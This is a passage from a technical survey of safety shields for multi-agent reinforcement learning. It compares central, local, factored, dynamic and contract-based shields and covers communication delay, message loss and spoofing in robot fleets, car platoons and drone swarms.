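Brorholt and colleagues put the promises in order, starting at the back of the platoon:

1. The rearmost car promises to keep its gap within the limits, without assuming anything about the other agents. The algorithm computes a shield that keeps this promise.
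2. For the next car, the algorithm removes from the model everything that the first promise rules out, including being hit from behind. It then computes a shield for this car's own promise in the smaller model.
3. Each later car may rely on the promises of all the cars behind it, and the algorithm repeats the same step.

Step 2 removes only what every correct shield for the first promise would prevent. The actual shield on the rearmost car may be stricter, but the safety rule still holds, because a stricter shield only reduces the set of possible runs, and a safety rule that holds for all of them also holds for any subset. The proof does require that the shields together always leave every agent at least one action.

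The order must not contain a cycle, because promises that depend on each other can all be true while the system is unsafe. Suppose one empty cell separates the two robots in the corridor. Blue promises to keep out of it if orange keeps out, and orange promises to keep out if blue does. If both enter and collide, neither has broken its promise, because neither promise's condition was met. A platoon has no cycle, because the rearmost car has nobody behind it. On a ring road, every car would have another behind it, so the method would have no car to start from. Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises but have to certify them all together.

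### Hours against seconds

The table compares the time needed to compute the two kinds of shield for the platoon.

| Platoon | Central shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, gaps up to 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 3 cars, gaps up to 200 m | Stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% complete | 6.5 seconds |
| 10 cars, gaps up to 200 m | Out of reach | The same 6.5-second shield, reused |

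The local method was about 1,500 times faster on the smaller problem. On the larger problem, the central computation would have taken more than two weeks at the pace of its first 12 hours.

The difference comes from the number of variables. Speeds in the model range from −10 to 20 m/s in steps of 2, so each car has 16 possible speeds. If gaps are whole metres, a local shield covers two speeds and one gap, which gives about 51,000 combinations. A central shield for three cars covers three speeds and two gaps, which gives about 162 million, and each additional car multiplies that number by more than 3,000. The local shield stays the same size however long the platoon is. Brorholt and colleagues also had to compute it only once, because all the cars observe the same kinds of variables and follow the same rule.

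The platoon suits this method unusually well because each car interacts only with its immediate neighbours. Brorholt and colleagues therefore also tested a chemical plant in which ten production units feed each other and two consumers, with some units supplying several others. Each unit has a storage tank, and its agent can open or close the flows into the tank but not those out of it. Computing the local shields took less than a second, while computing a central shield was again infeasible.

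### Training one agent after another

The same promises can make learning easier. Brorholt and colleagues use them for cascading learning, which trains the agents one at a time so that one agent's ongoing learning does not break another's finished policy. Each agent starts training only after every agent that affects its observations has finished.

In the platoon, a car's observations depend on the car ahead but not on the car behind, because the shields prevent the car behind from hitting it. Training can therefore start with the car just behind the front one and move towards the rear, in the opposite direction to the promises. Each car trains behind cars that already have the policies they will use after deployment, so its situation does not change later.

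Brorholt and colleagues tested this on ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents. They scored the driving by summing the gaps between cars over a 100-second episode, with a smaller total being better.

| Method | Shielded | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Yes | 71,871 on average |
| One central learner for all cars | Yes | Only slightly better than random |
| Cascading learning | Yes | As low as 26,435 |
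| MAPPO | No | 16,854 at best, often above 100,000 |

If each of the nine cars adds one gap per second, the best cascading result corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training groups of agents, achieved about 19 metres in its best run, but its cars drove very close together at the risk of a crash. In other runs, penalties for unsafe states worsened its score, and many violations remained at the end of training, while the shielded cars had none.

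The central learner did poorly because it had to choose among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions. It trained behind the same local shields as the cascading learners, so its result is not evidence against central shields. Nobody could compute a central shield for ten cars, so the experiment cannot show how much closer together the cars might have driven with one.

In the chemical plant, where the cost was the price of material bought from outside, cascading learning had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for the central learner and 291 for MAPPO at its best. But cascading learning is not guaranteed in general to find the lowest total cost, because each agent minimizes only its own. Brorholt and colleagues prove only that, if every agent finds a unique best policy, no agent can change its policy without raising some agent's cost. The method also fails if the agents affect each other in a cycle.

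### Who writes the promises

The designer has to supply the promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art" and leave automating the search to future work, perhaps with an algorithm that tries many candidates and improves the best ones. In the platoon, the promises follow from the safety rule, which already limits every gap.

The chemical plant's safety rule says that no tank may overflow and that the two tanks supplying the consumers may not run empty. The agent for one of these two tanks cannot keep it from running empty on its own, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes, so it has to rely on the units that feed it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit not to run empty, although the original rule did not require this of the other eight. The stronger requirement makes local shields possible, but it forbids some harmless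 behaviour, such as letting a tank run dry when the units it feeds have plenty in stock.

A promise must also assign the duty to the right agent. Human drivers already assume that the car behind will keep its distance, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns this convention into a formal rule. On a single-lane road, the rear car alone must keep a gap large enough to stop in, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes such rules as contracts that each driver must follow and may assume the others will follow.

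Because the duty applies only to the car behind, a car can calculate its acceleration limit with respect to each of the other cars separately and obey the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if the front car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car between a braking car and a fast one would have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Resolving this contradiction would require checking all the vehicles together.

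## Shields by region, and what each design must communicate

Most vehicles are too far apart to affect each other, so a shield doesn't need to check all of them together. Two cars at opposite ends of a town, for example, cannot collide in the next second. Factored and dynamic shields therefore check actions jointly only among agents that are close to each other. They keep much of a central shield's permissiveness, but the agents have to keep communicating.

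### A shield for each block of the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into blocks and compute a shield for each block in advance. Each time step has three stages:

1. The algorithm finds the shield that covers each robot. If a robot's proposed move would take it across a border, the algorithm turns the move into a request to leave one shield and join another.
2. Each shield checks the moves and requests in its own block, and replaces unsafe ones with a default action such as "stay".
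3. A robot may cross a border only if both shields allow it. Otherwise it takes the default action.

In the corridor, the border lies between cells 3 and 4. If blue stays in cell 3 while orange tries to move left from cell 4, the right-hand shield allows orange to leave, but the left-hand shield does not allow it to join because blue is in the way. Orange therefore stays in cell 4.

This could endanger a third robot, green, that wants to follow orange from cell 5 into cell 4. If the right-hand shield let green move and the neighbouring shield then refused orange, green would hit orange. The right-hand shield therefore has to assume that any robot asking to leave may be refused, and make green wait until orange has gone. Green has to wait even when blue also moves left and all three robots could safely advance together, which a central shield would allow.

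ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested factored shields with two robots on their four grid maps, using blocks of three by three cells. The robots never collided, and they needed between 0.3 and 2.1 more steps than with a central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that switching between shields can cause such delays. On the MIT map, the average reward fell from 74 to 38, although the robots took only 1.6 more steps. Each extra step lowers the reward by 1 point, so waiting at borders cannot explain most of that loss.

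They then tested four agents in two navigation tasks for which they could not compute a central shield. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents averaged about 207 collisions in the "cross" task and 14,419 in the "antipodal" task, while agents with factored shields had none. The shielded agents' reward was similar to that of unshielded agents in the cross task but lower in the antipodal task. Some loss is expected there, because the penalty for a collision was only 1 point and unshielded agents could gain reward from risky moves.

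### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders can delay robots even when the way ahead is clear. Xiao and colleagues avoid this with dynamic shields, which merge when agents meet and split when they separate. At each step, their algorithm groups the agents, for example by position. It keeps a group's shield if the group has not changed and the shield's look-ahead has not expired. Otherwise, it recomputes the shield.

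On grid maps with four robots, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions during training. The robots with dynamic shields earned higher rewards and reached their targets in fewer steps.

Looking k steps ahead does not guarantee safety forever, and this limitation also applies to deciding when shields should merge. Two cars driving towards each other in a single lane at their top speed of 7 cells per step, each able to slow down by 1 per step, need 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 cells each to stop, or 42 together. If their shields merge only when the cars could meet within two steps, the cars are at most 28 cells apart by then, so the merged shield has no safe joint action left even though it has all the information it needs.

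### What happens in a crowd

Both designs save computation by assuming that few agents interact at once. Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields do not save significant computation when many agents interact at once.

In a block of nine cells, two robots with five actions each have 81 combinations of positions and 25 joint actions, which makes 2,025 cases to classify, not counting requests to join and leave. Each additional robot multiplies the number by 45, compared with 250 on the 50-cell map discussed earlier. Four robots in the block have about 4.1 million cases, and nine have more than 700 trillion. The designer therefore has to limit how many robots a shield can cover, and a shield built for two would have to keep a third out of the block. Smaller blocks require less computation but create more borders.

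Dynamic shields have no such limit, but when agents crowd together, their shields merge into a single central shield and the computation grows. With factored shields, crowding instead causes queues at the borders.

### Who sends what to whom

The designs also differ in how much the agents have to communicate while they operate.

| Design | What agents send | Recipient | How often | Assumption about delay |
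|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | State and proposed action | One controller, which replies to each agent | Every step | All reports and replies arrive within the step |
| Factored shields | State and proposed action, and requests to leave or join | The shield for the block, and its neighbour at a border | Every step | Both shields can answer a crossing request within the step |
| Dynamic shields | Position for grouping, and proposed action when shields have merged | Whatever computes the groups, and the shared shield | Every step | Agents find each other early enough to merge safely |
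| Local shields | Nothing, if sensors supply what the shield needs | Nobody | Never | Sensor readings are up to date |

Suppose 100 agents each report to a central shield ten times a second and receive an answer to every report. That makes 100 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 messages a second, which may be a modest load for a good network. But the shield cannot check the joint action until the last report arrives. If each report independently has a 1% chance of being late, at least one is late in about 63% of steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing that to 1% of steps would require cutting each report's chance of being late to about 0.01%.

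If the same 100 agents report to factored shields, the total number of messages may be about the same, but a shield with two agents in its block waits for only two reports. At least one of them is late in about 2% of steps. Factored shields therefore mainly reduce waiting time. Dynamic shields offer a similar advantage while groups are small, but Xiao and colleagues' algorithm takes the states and actions of all agents as input. A real fleet would need a way to discover nearby agents without collecting all of that data in one place.

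Local shields can work without messages, but they need working sensors. If a car in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon received its measurements of the car ahead by radio, delays would matter for its shield too.

### How few messages are enough?

An agent may not need another agent's full state at every step. Yang, Yu and Ozay (2025), in *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication*, look for controllers that satisfy safety constraints with as few messages as possible. For each pair of agents, they use a matrix to describe how the sender's measurements over time affect the receiver's actions. The rank of this matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of messages needed. If the rank is 1, the sender can combine its measurements into a single number and send it once.

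Finding the lowest possible rank is hard, so Yang and colleagues minimize an approximation of it. In simulations of ten time steps, they compared their controllers with an existing method that did not distinguish messages within an agent from messages between agents.

| Task | Messages with existing method | Messages with new method | Possible without messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles that measure their own positions | 16 | 0 | Yes |
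| Two vehicles, one of which can only measure its position relative to the other | 25 | 12 | No |
| Two vehicles that measure different coordinates | 16 | 4 | No |
| Four vehicles, three of which can only measure relative positions | 94 | 44 | No |

In another task, one vehicle had little control over its motion and faced large disturbances. A single message was enough because the other vehicle had already moved closer than necessary to leave room for error. Delay made messages less useful. When the vehicles measured different coordinates, a two-step delay raised the number of messages from 4 to 14.

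The results show that sensors strongly affect how much agents must communicate. But the distance limits in these tasks required vehicles to stay close together, not to keep apart, so a designer cannot tell from the results how many messages collision avoidance would take.

### Late messages

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) computes shields that account for delayed input and still guarantee safety, and applies them to autonomous driving. This can require a lot of computation, because a safety game with delay is equivalent to an ordinary game with exponentially many states (*Towards Responsible AI*, thesis, 2025). If a shield receives the positions of two robots three steps late, it also has to account for the joint actions they have taken since. With 25 possible joint actions per step, there are 25³ = 15,625 possible sequences for each observed state.

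A less demanding approach is to keep agents further apart. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) give each car its own safety filter. The filter uses messages from nearby cars and widens its safety margins because those messages may be out of date. If it finds no safe action, the car makes an emergency stop. They also train the cars with delayed messages.

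Messages between Smith and colleagues' one-tenth-scale cars took 10 to 20 milliseconds to arrive, but they put the delay in production networks at 50 to 200 milliseconds. The cars sent messages five times a second, so waiting for the next message could add another 200 milliseconds. With the longest production delay, a car's information could be 400 milliseconds old, and a car at 30 m/s travels 12 metres in that time.

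In tests on two small tracks with up to two obstacles, the cars with the full system had no collisions. Without communication, they had one collision in each test with obstacles. In simulation, communication also reduced the share of actions the filter had to change, from 18.7% to 11.4%.

Further simulations separated the effects of the filter and of training with delay. Each result comes from 50 test episodes.

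| System | Delay | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, trained with delay | Varying from 0 to 5 steps | 0 |
| Filter, trained with delay | 2 steps | 2 |
| Filter, trained without delay | 2 steps | 15 |
| No filter | 2 steps | 42 |

The filter did not prevent every collision, although Smith and colleagues say it provides formal safety guarantees. If the filter could enforce safety whatever the learner proposed, training without delay would have made the cars less efficient but no less safe. Some assumption behind the guarantees must therefore have failed in these tests.

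Drones can also wait for late messages before they change course. In *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023), each drone plans its own path and broadcasts it, but continues on its old path for a fixed waiting period. If another drone's path conflicts with the new one, the drone discards the new path and plans again. The waiting period must be at least as long as the longest possible message delay. If two drones broadcast conflicting paths, the path sent first then reaches the other drone before that drone's waiting period ends, so at least one of them detects the conflict in time.

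Kondo and colleagues simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle, with 100 runs at each delay. Their method avoided collisions in every run at delays from 0 to 300 milliseconds. Its predecessor, MADER, avoided them in 95% of runs without added delay, but only 70% at 300 milliseconds. EDG-Team, a method that plans jointly for drones in crowded areas, avoided them in 99% to 100% of runs, which suggests that regional coordination can also tolerate some delay.

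Waiting slows the drones down. In simulations with ten moving obstacles and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the average journey took 15.8 seconds with the new method and 10.5 seconds with MADER. MADER already avoided collisions in 99% of those runs, so eliminating the remaining collisions added 5.3 seconds to the average journey.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the longest message delay. In flights with real drones, the waiting period was 50 milliseconds, which was too short about a quarter of the time, and some messages took much longer. No drones collided, but the proof did not cover those cases. Kondo and colleagues also say their method does not handle messages that never arrive.

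### Lost messages

A lost message can make a safe joint action unsafe. In the corridor, a central shield may tell both robots to move left. If only orange receives the instruction and blue stays where it is by default, orange hits blue.

To tolerate lost messages, the shield can approve a joint action only if it is still safe when any of the robots takes the default action instead. With "stay" as the default, this rules out both robots moving left and both moving right. The remaining four joint actions are the ones local shields allow, so in this state the central shield is no longer more permissive than local shields when messages are unreliable.

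Confirmations can restore some of the advantage. The shield could tell blue to move left at a set time, then wait for blue to confirm before sending orange the same instruction. If orange's message is lost, blue moves and orange stays, which is safe. But the robots have to wait for an extra exchange, and blue has to move as confirmed even if it receives no further messages. Confirming one robot at a time does not work when robots move round in a circle, since each needs the next one to move.

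Other methods accept some risk or delay. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) presents a remote controller for a single system whose messages can arrive late or get lost at random. The method calculates a probability that the system stays safe, whereas a shield with perfect communication would guarantee safety. In *Communication-Aware Asynchronous Distributed Trajectory Optimization for UAV Swarm* (2025), six drones plan their paths together over unreliable links. When each link worked with a probability of 50%, the paths were largely the same as with perfect communication but took longer to compute. The paper recommends against using the method at 30%. A shield that has to approve the next movement often cannot wait for another message the way a planner can.

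### False messages

A central shield that receives a false position may approve an action that causes a collision. An attacker can also imitate the controller or pretend to be several robots at once.

In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), each robot ignores a communication link until it has enough evidence that the link is genuine. A detector on the robot repeatedly scores the link's trustworthiness from evidence such as properties of the radio signal. The robot calculates a range of plausible values for the link's average score and uses the link only when the whole range is above one half. An ordinary statistical test may eventually accept a bad link by chance if it is repeated often enough, so the method uses ranges that remain valid however often the robot checks them.

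In 35 trials with real robots, five legitimate robots tried to agree on a direction while three malicious ones used nine identities between them. With the permitted error probability set at 5%, the method never trusted a compromised link, and it needed about 40 scores per link to classify every link correctly. An earlier method, which trusted links from the start and learned to exclude the bad ones, let in about 70 malicious messages per trial. In every trial with that method, the robots settled on a direction outside the range of their starting directions. In simulations with 500 legitimate and 500 malicious robots, the new method still trusted no compromised link, and perfect classification took about 91 scores per link.

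At ten scores a second, 40 scores take four seconds, during which a robot may also ignore genuine messages. A shield that uses this method must therefore keep the robot safe without messages at first. The detector must also recognize the relevant attack better than chance. Radio signals may reveal that one transmitter is pretending to be several robots, but not that an honest robot has a faulty position sensor.

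Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, use a more gradual approach, in which a robot weighs how confident it is that its neighbours are genuine. Adjusting this confidence can make the robots coordinate better but finish the task more slowly, or the reverse. Gradual trust may suit robots that are agreeing on a direction, but a collision shield cannot safely act on a false position even once.

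### Losing the central controller

*Coral* (2025), which describes a software framework for robots, notes that coordinating a fleet from one central process places heavy demands on the network and leaves a robot that loses its connection unable to recover by itself.

Backup controllers solve part of this problem. *SWARM+* (2026), a system for distributing computing jobs, gives each group several coordinators. When the experimenters shut down one coordinator after 60 seconds, the average time to assign a job remained 0.81 seconds. Some jobs being sent to the failed coordinator may not have finished before the experiment ended. A computing job can usually be restarted, but a moving robot may need an answer immediately. A backup controller also does not help a robot whose own radio has failed.

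A robot can instead switch to local control. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), robots follow a joint plan while they are connected, and an isolated robot continues using only its onboard resources. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) lists other reasons to switch, including suspicious commands, a low battery and an emergency that develops faster than the central planner can respond.

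Switching to a local list of permitted moves can be unsafe, because the list is designed for a case where the other robots keep to their own lists, and robots still under central control may be making moves that those lists forbid. The designer therefore has to set a time after which silence counts as lost contact, and make sure that every move the central shield approves before then is compatible with the switch.

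Each design needs a different fallback:

- Under a central shield, each robot needs a stored manoeuvre that is safe whether or not the others have also lost contact.
- Under factored shields, a robot without contact must not cross a border, and the shield has to keep other robots away from wherever it might be.
- Under dynamic shields, robots that cannot merge their shields need local ones that keep them safe without joint checking.
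- Local shields can carry on as before, unless they depend on measurements from other robots.

The usual fallback is to stop, but a "stay" action does not always stop an agent. In Xiao and colleagues' particle tasks, an agent that chose "stay" continued at its current speed. They added a "brake" action for the tests with known dynamics, and a fast agent needed more distance to stop. A default action that works on a grid can therefore cause a collision when agents have momentum.

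Waiting for instructions can be dangerous. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions*, Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) schedule several drones that share one mobile charging station. If the central scheduler fails and the drones hover, their batteries run down. If they all return at once, they compete for the charger. Each drone therefore stores a path and a return time that differs from the others', and follows that plan if it receives no message by a deadline. The scheduler has to send these plans while it still works, and the drones need enough charge to carry them out.

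## Safe joint behaviour that separate checks rule out

Local shields can work without messages, but they have to forbid some safe joint actions. How much they forbid depends on the assumptions about other agents built into each agent's check. Adalat and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each pick 0 or 1, where only (1,1) is unsafe. Picking 1 could mean driving through a doorway wide enough for one robot, and 0 could mean waiting. The team's reward is highest for (1,0), so agent 1 should go through while agent 2 waits.

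| Type of check | Agent 1 may pick | Agent 2 may pick | Joint actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | Depends on agent 2 | Depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Separate checks, safe whatever the other does | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Separate checks, safe if the other cooperates | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | All four, including (1,1) |
| Agent 2 promises to pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
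| Agent 1 promises to pick 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

If each check has to allow for anything the other agent might do, neither agent ever uses the doorway. If each check assumes the other agent will cooperate, both may enter at once. If agent 2 promises to wait, agent 1 can safely go, which restores the best joint action.

No pair of lists can allow all three safe joint actions, because lists that allow both (1,0) and (0,1) also allow the unsafe (1,1). But the team only needs (1,0), so separate checks don't have to reduce its reward if the designer knows which safe actions to keep. The splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues would find one of the two larger pairs of lists in the table without considering reward. Adalat and colleagues try to choose the lists by reward.

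### How contract shields work

Adalat and colleagues define a contract as a set of promises, one for each agent. One of their test environments, Pressure Plate, has two doors that each stay open only while an agent stands on a plate. Two agents hold the doors open for a third, the runner, who has to reach a goal. The safety rule is that a runner who has entered or passed a door must always have a way back until somebody reaches the goal.

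If the holders could step off their plates at any time, the runner could get trapped, so an independent check has to keep the runner out of the doors. In the contract, each holder promises not to leave its plate before the goal is reached, and the runner promises to obey the safety rule. The runner's check can then allow the runner through the doors.

The method turns a contract into local shields in four steps:

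1. It checks that the promises together imply the safety rule.
2. It translates each promise into a small automaton that enters a bad state once the agent has irreparably broken the promise. It combines these automata with the model of the environment, so that each combined state records both the situation and the status of every promise.
3. It finds the combined states from which the agents can keep all their promises forever, and certifies the contract if the starting state is one of them.
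4. For each of these states, it chooses a list of allowed actions for every agent. It prefers the lists with the most individual actions in total.

Step 3 uses the same kind of repeated elimination as the synthesis of a central shield. It starts with W₀, the set of all combined states, and computes

Wₖ₊₁ = {x in Wₖ : no promise is broken in x, and there are non-empty lists R₁, …, Rₙ such that every joint action in R₁ × … × Rₙ leads only to states in Wₖ}

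until a pass removes nothing.

The definition allows lists with only one action each, so a state survives whenever it has at least one suitable joint action. A contract therefore passes step 3 exactly when a central controller could keep all the promises, and a certified contract may leave the agents little choice. In the doorway, step 4 would find one of the larger pairs of lists even if the only promise were the safety rule itself, but an arbitrary tie-break would decide which agent may go. If agent 2 makes an explicit promise, agent 1 is the one that may go.

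Certification also doesn't test whether each agent can work out which list applies. Adalat and colleagues state a separate condition that an agent must be able to determine its list from the current contract and its own observations so far. This is easy if all the agents observe the full state, but it can be the hardest part of the problem if their observations are limited.

### Why promises can depend on each other

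Unlike the ordered promises of Brorholt and colleagues, a contract lets each agent rely on the promises of all the others, which seems to make the argument circular.

Circular arguments are sometimes valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two programs, one controlling a number c and the other a number d. Both numbers start at 0, and each program repeatedly sets its own number to the other's. The first program is guaranteed to keep c at 0 as long as d stays at 0, and the second is guaranteed to do the reverse. Both numbers do stay at 0, because for either to change, one program would first have to violate its guarantee while its assumption still held.

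The same programs can also guarantee that c will eventually be 1 if d eventually is, and vice versa. But both numbers stay at 0 forever. The circular argument fails here because there is no first moment at which either program breaks its guarantee. Circular reasoning therefore works much better for safety properties than for liveness properties.

A deadline would turn such a promise into a safety property, as with the drone's 30-minute limit. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) includes time limits in contracts that divide a team's task among its members.

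Another difficulty is that robots moving simultaneously can break their promises in the same step. This is how blue and orange could both enter the empty cell in the corridor, although each had promised to keep out if the other did. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) uses a stricter kind of promise, which must hold for one step longer than its assumption. If orange has kept out through step n, blue must keep out through step n + 1, and vice versa. Since both have kept out so far, both must keep out at the next step.

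Contract shields avoid the difficulty in a different way, with a safety proof that never uses circular reasoning between agents. The agents start in a state that step 3 kept, and every combination of actions on their lists leads to another such state. No promise is broken in any of these states, and the promises together imply the safety rule, so the rule holds at every step as long as the model is correct and all agents keep to their lists.

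The drawback is that certification has to examine all the agents together. This is hard to avoid because, as Maier (2003) shows in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, a circular proof rule that examines only one component at a time either accepts some false conclusions or rejects some valid ones.

### Choosing a contract by reward

Before training, Adalat and colleagues generate many candidate contracts and keep those that pass certification. During training, they choose among these with a multi-armed bandit, a method for deciding how often to try several options whose payoffs are unknown. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the bandit records the team's average return. After trying every contract once, it picks the one with the highest value of

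μ + β√(log(1 + N) / n)

where μ is the contract's average return, n is the number of blocks it has had and N is the total number of blocks for all contracts. The square root favours contracts that the agents have rarely tried, and β sets how strongly. Older results count for less, because a contract that suited the agents early in training may not suit them later.

The bandit changes contracts only between episodes. Suppose agent 1 is in the doorway under a contract that makes agent 2 wait. If the bandit then switched to a contract that gives agent 2 the doorway, agent 2 could drive into agent 1. Starting a new episode puts the agents back in a state that the new contract covers.

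The agents have to agree on the current contract during training, so they need some communication between blocks. After deployment they need none, as long as each can work out its own list.

Adalat and colleagues prove that this approach can recover the best safe policy if the library contains a suitable contract. A contract is suitable if its lists include each agent's action under that policy in every state the policy reaches. When all agents observe the full state, at least one best safe policy picks a single joint action in each state, so lists that allow only those actions would be enough.

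But writing such lists would require knowing the best policy in advance, so the proof moves the problem from choosing actions to choosing contracts. It also doesn't guarantee that the bandit will settle on the right contract or that the agents will learn the best policy under it.

### Results in six simulated environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants in six environments. Eight variants had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two had contract shields. They ran each setting three times for a million steps. The table shows how many contracts they considered.

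| Environment | Safety rule | Learning agents | Candidates | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep every gap within its limits | 2 | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | Keep each agent's reserved route clear | 2 | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | Never let a train get deadlocked | 2 | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Never fail to pick up an item of food | 2 | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | Always leave the runner a way back | 3 | 2 | 1 |
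| RWARE | Give way to a robot carrying a requested shelf | 2 | 1,369 | 16 |

In Car Platoon, Flatland and Level-Based Foraging, independent local checks were possible, but agents with contract shields earned more reward, approaching that of a shielded learner under central control. In the other three environments, the safety rule did not allow independent checks. In Connector, for example, the route owner cannot force another agent off the reserved cells, so the other agent has to guarantee that it will stay off them.

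RWARE simulates robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse. When a robot without a load is directly in front of one carrying a requested shelf, the rule requires the unloaded robot to be out of the way after both have moved. In some situations, no single action by the robot in front satisfies the rule for every action the robot behind could take. An independent check would then leave the robot in front with no allowed actions, while a contract shield can choose compatible lists of allowed actions for both robots.

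None of the 16 certified contracts in RWARE contained promises stricter than the safety rule, so the robots seem to have benefited from having their lists certified together rather than from any extra promise. Melcer and colleagues' splitting method also produces lists that are safe in combination, but Adalat and colleagues did not include it among the 15 variants. Adalat and colleagues' results therefore show that contracts can do better than independent checks, but not that contracts do better than lists split from a central shield. The RWARE test is also much simpler than a real warehouse, because it has only two robots and the simulator resolves collisions by itself.

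The number of possible contracts grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has 64 candidate promises, two agents have 4,096 combinations, three have 262,144 and four have about 16.8 million. Adalat and colleagues considered only short promises and capped the number of candidates. In every environment except RWARE, the number they considered is one more than the cap, which suggests the search stopped before it ran out of candidates. In Pressure Plate, the search considered only two candidates, so the bandit had only one certified contract to choose from.

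Each candidate also requires a fixed-point computation over the combined states of all agents. Choosing contracts during training added little time, but the reported training times exclude building the library. The method removes the central controller at runtime but may need thousands of central computations beforehand.

### When agents see different things

An agent that cannot tell several states apart may take an action only if its list allows that action in all of them. Lists that work well in each state separately can therefore have no action in common.

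Melcer and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose between two actions. In one state they must choose the same action, and in another they must choose different ones. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 cannot. If the designer decides that agent 1 always takes the first action, agent 2 must take the first action in one state and the second in the other, which it cannot do. The problem disappears if agent 2 always takes the first action and agent 1 adapts its choice to the state.

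A splitting algorithm therefore has to choose the lists for all states together. Melcer and colleagues first compute a central shield and find, for every state, all the safe sets of lists that cannot be extended. They then use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of conditions. The solver has to meet three conditions:

- It must choose one set of lists for each state.
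- If the chosen set leaves out one of an agent's actions, the agent must not take that action after any observation that the state could produce.
- Every observation must leave the agent at least one allowed action.

Local shields can be easy to find even when agents have limited sight. In one test, robots on the familiar grid maps could see each other only up to two cells away. Robots further apart than that could not collide in the next step, so states that looked the same to them allowed the same actions. Even a simple algorithm that chose the lists of allowed actions for each state separately could find local shields.

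The SAT solver was necessary in a test called Flashlight. Two agents had to move at every step and could normally see only adjacent cells. Each had a flashlight that let the agents see each other up to five cells away for one step, then needed time to recharge. An agent that had just seen the other far away could be sure the other was not yet close, but only if its shield stored the observation. Melcer and colleagues therefore let the shields use one or two earlier observations.

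The table shows the average return from random starting positions. Unshielded agents also had about five to seven safety violations per 100 episodes in these settings.

| Grid | Steps to recharge | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one earlier observation | Local shields, two earlier observations | Central shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 |
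| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | Not tested | 16.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | Not tested | 38.9 |

Memory made up for much of the limited visibility, especially when the flashlight took a long time to recharge, but it also made the shields harder to compute. On the smaller grid, splitting the central shield took less than 0.1 seconds without memory, 3 seconds with one earlier observation and 273 seconds with two. The number of variables in the SAT problem rose from about 15,000 to 26 million.

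On the larger grid with a two-step recharge, agents with local shields and some memory did better than those with a central shield. But the central shield's results varied a lot across the ten runs, with a standard error of 14.3, and the central shield did better when starting positions were fixed. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield can make learning harder because it may allow an action at one moment and block it at another, depending on something the agent cannot see. The environment then seems to the agent to change unpredictably. A local shield always responds the same way to the same observations.

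Yang and Yoshida, whose shields also store earlier observations, tested three robots moving at random on a four-by-four grid where nine obstacles left only seven free cells.

| Shield | Cells visible in each direction | Collisions | Shield failures | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
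| Less restrictive | 1 | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
| Less restrictive | 2 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

A shield fails when it cannot guarantee that any of its robot's available actions is safe. Letting robots see two cells ahead instead of one cut the share of runs with a shield failure from 0.414 to 0.022 and doubled the share in which all robots reached their targets. This is probably because two robots with an empty cell between them can both move into it, and a robot that sees only one cell ahead cannot tell when this might happen.

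There were no collisions at either distance, but that does not show that the shields with one-cell sight are safe enough to deploy. A real robot whose shield has failed still has to do something, even if it only stays in place, and the shield cannot guarantee that this is safe.

Agents can sometimes avoid collisions without any sight. Yang and Yoshida describe two blind robots on a small grid whose starting positions and targets are known. The designer gives them a three-step timetable that takes both to their targets without a collision, and each robot only has to count steps. The timetable works because it fixes every move in advance, so the robots could not respond to an unexpected obstacle.

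### What still requires shared information

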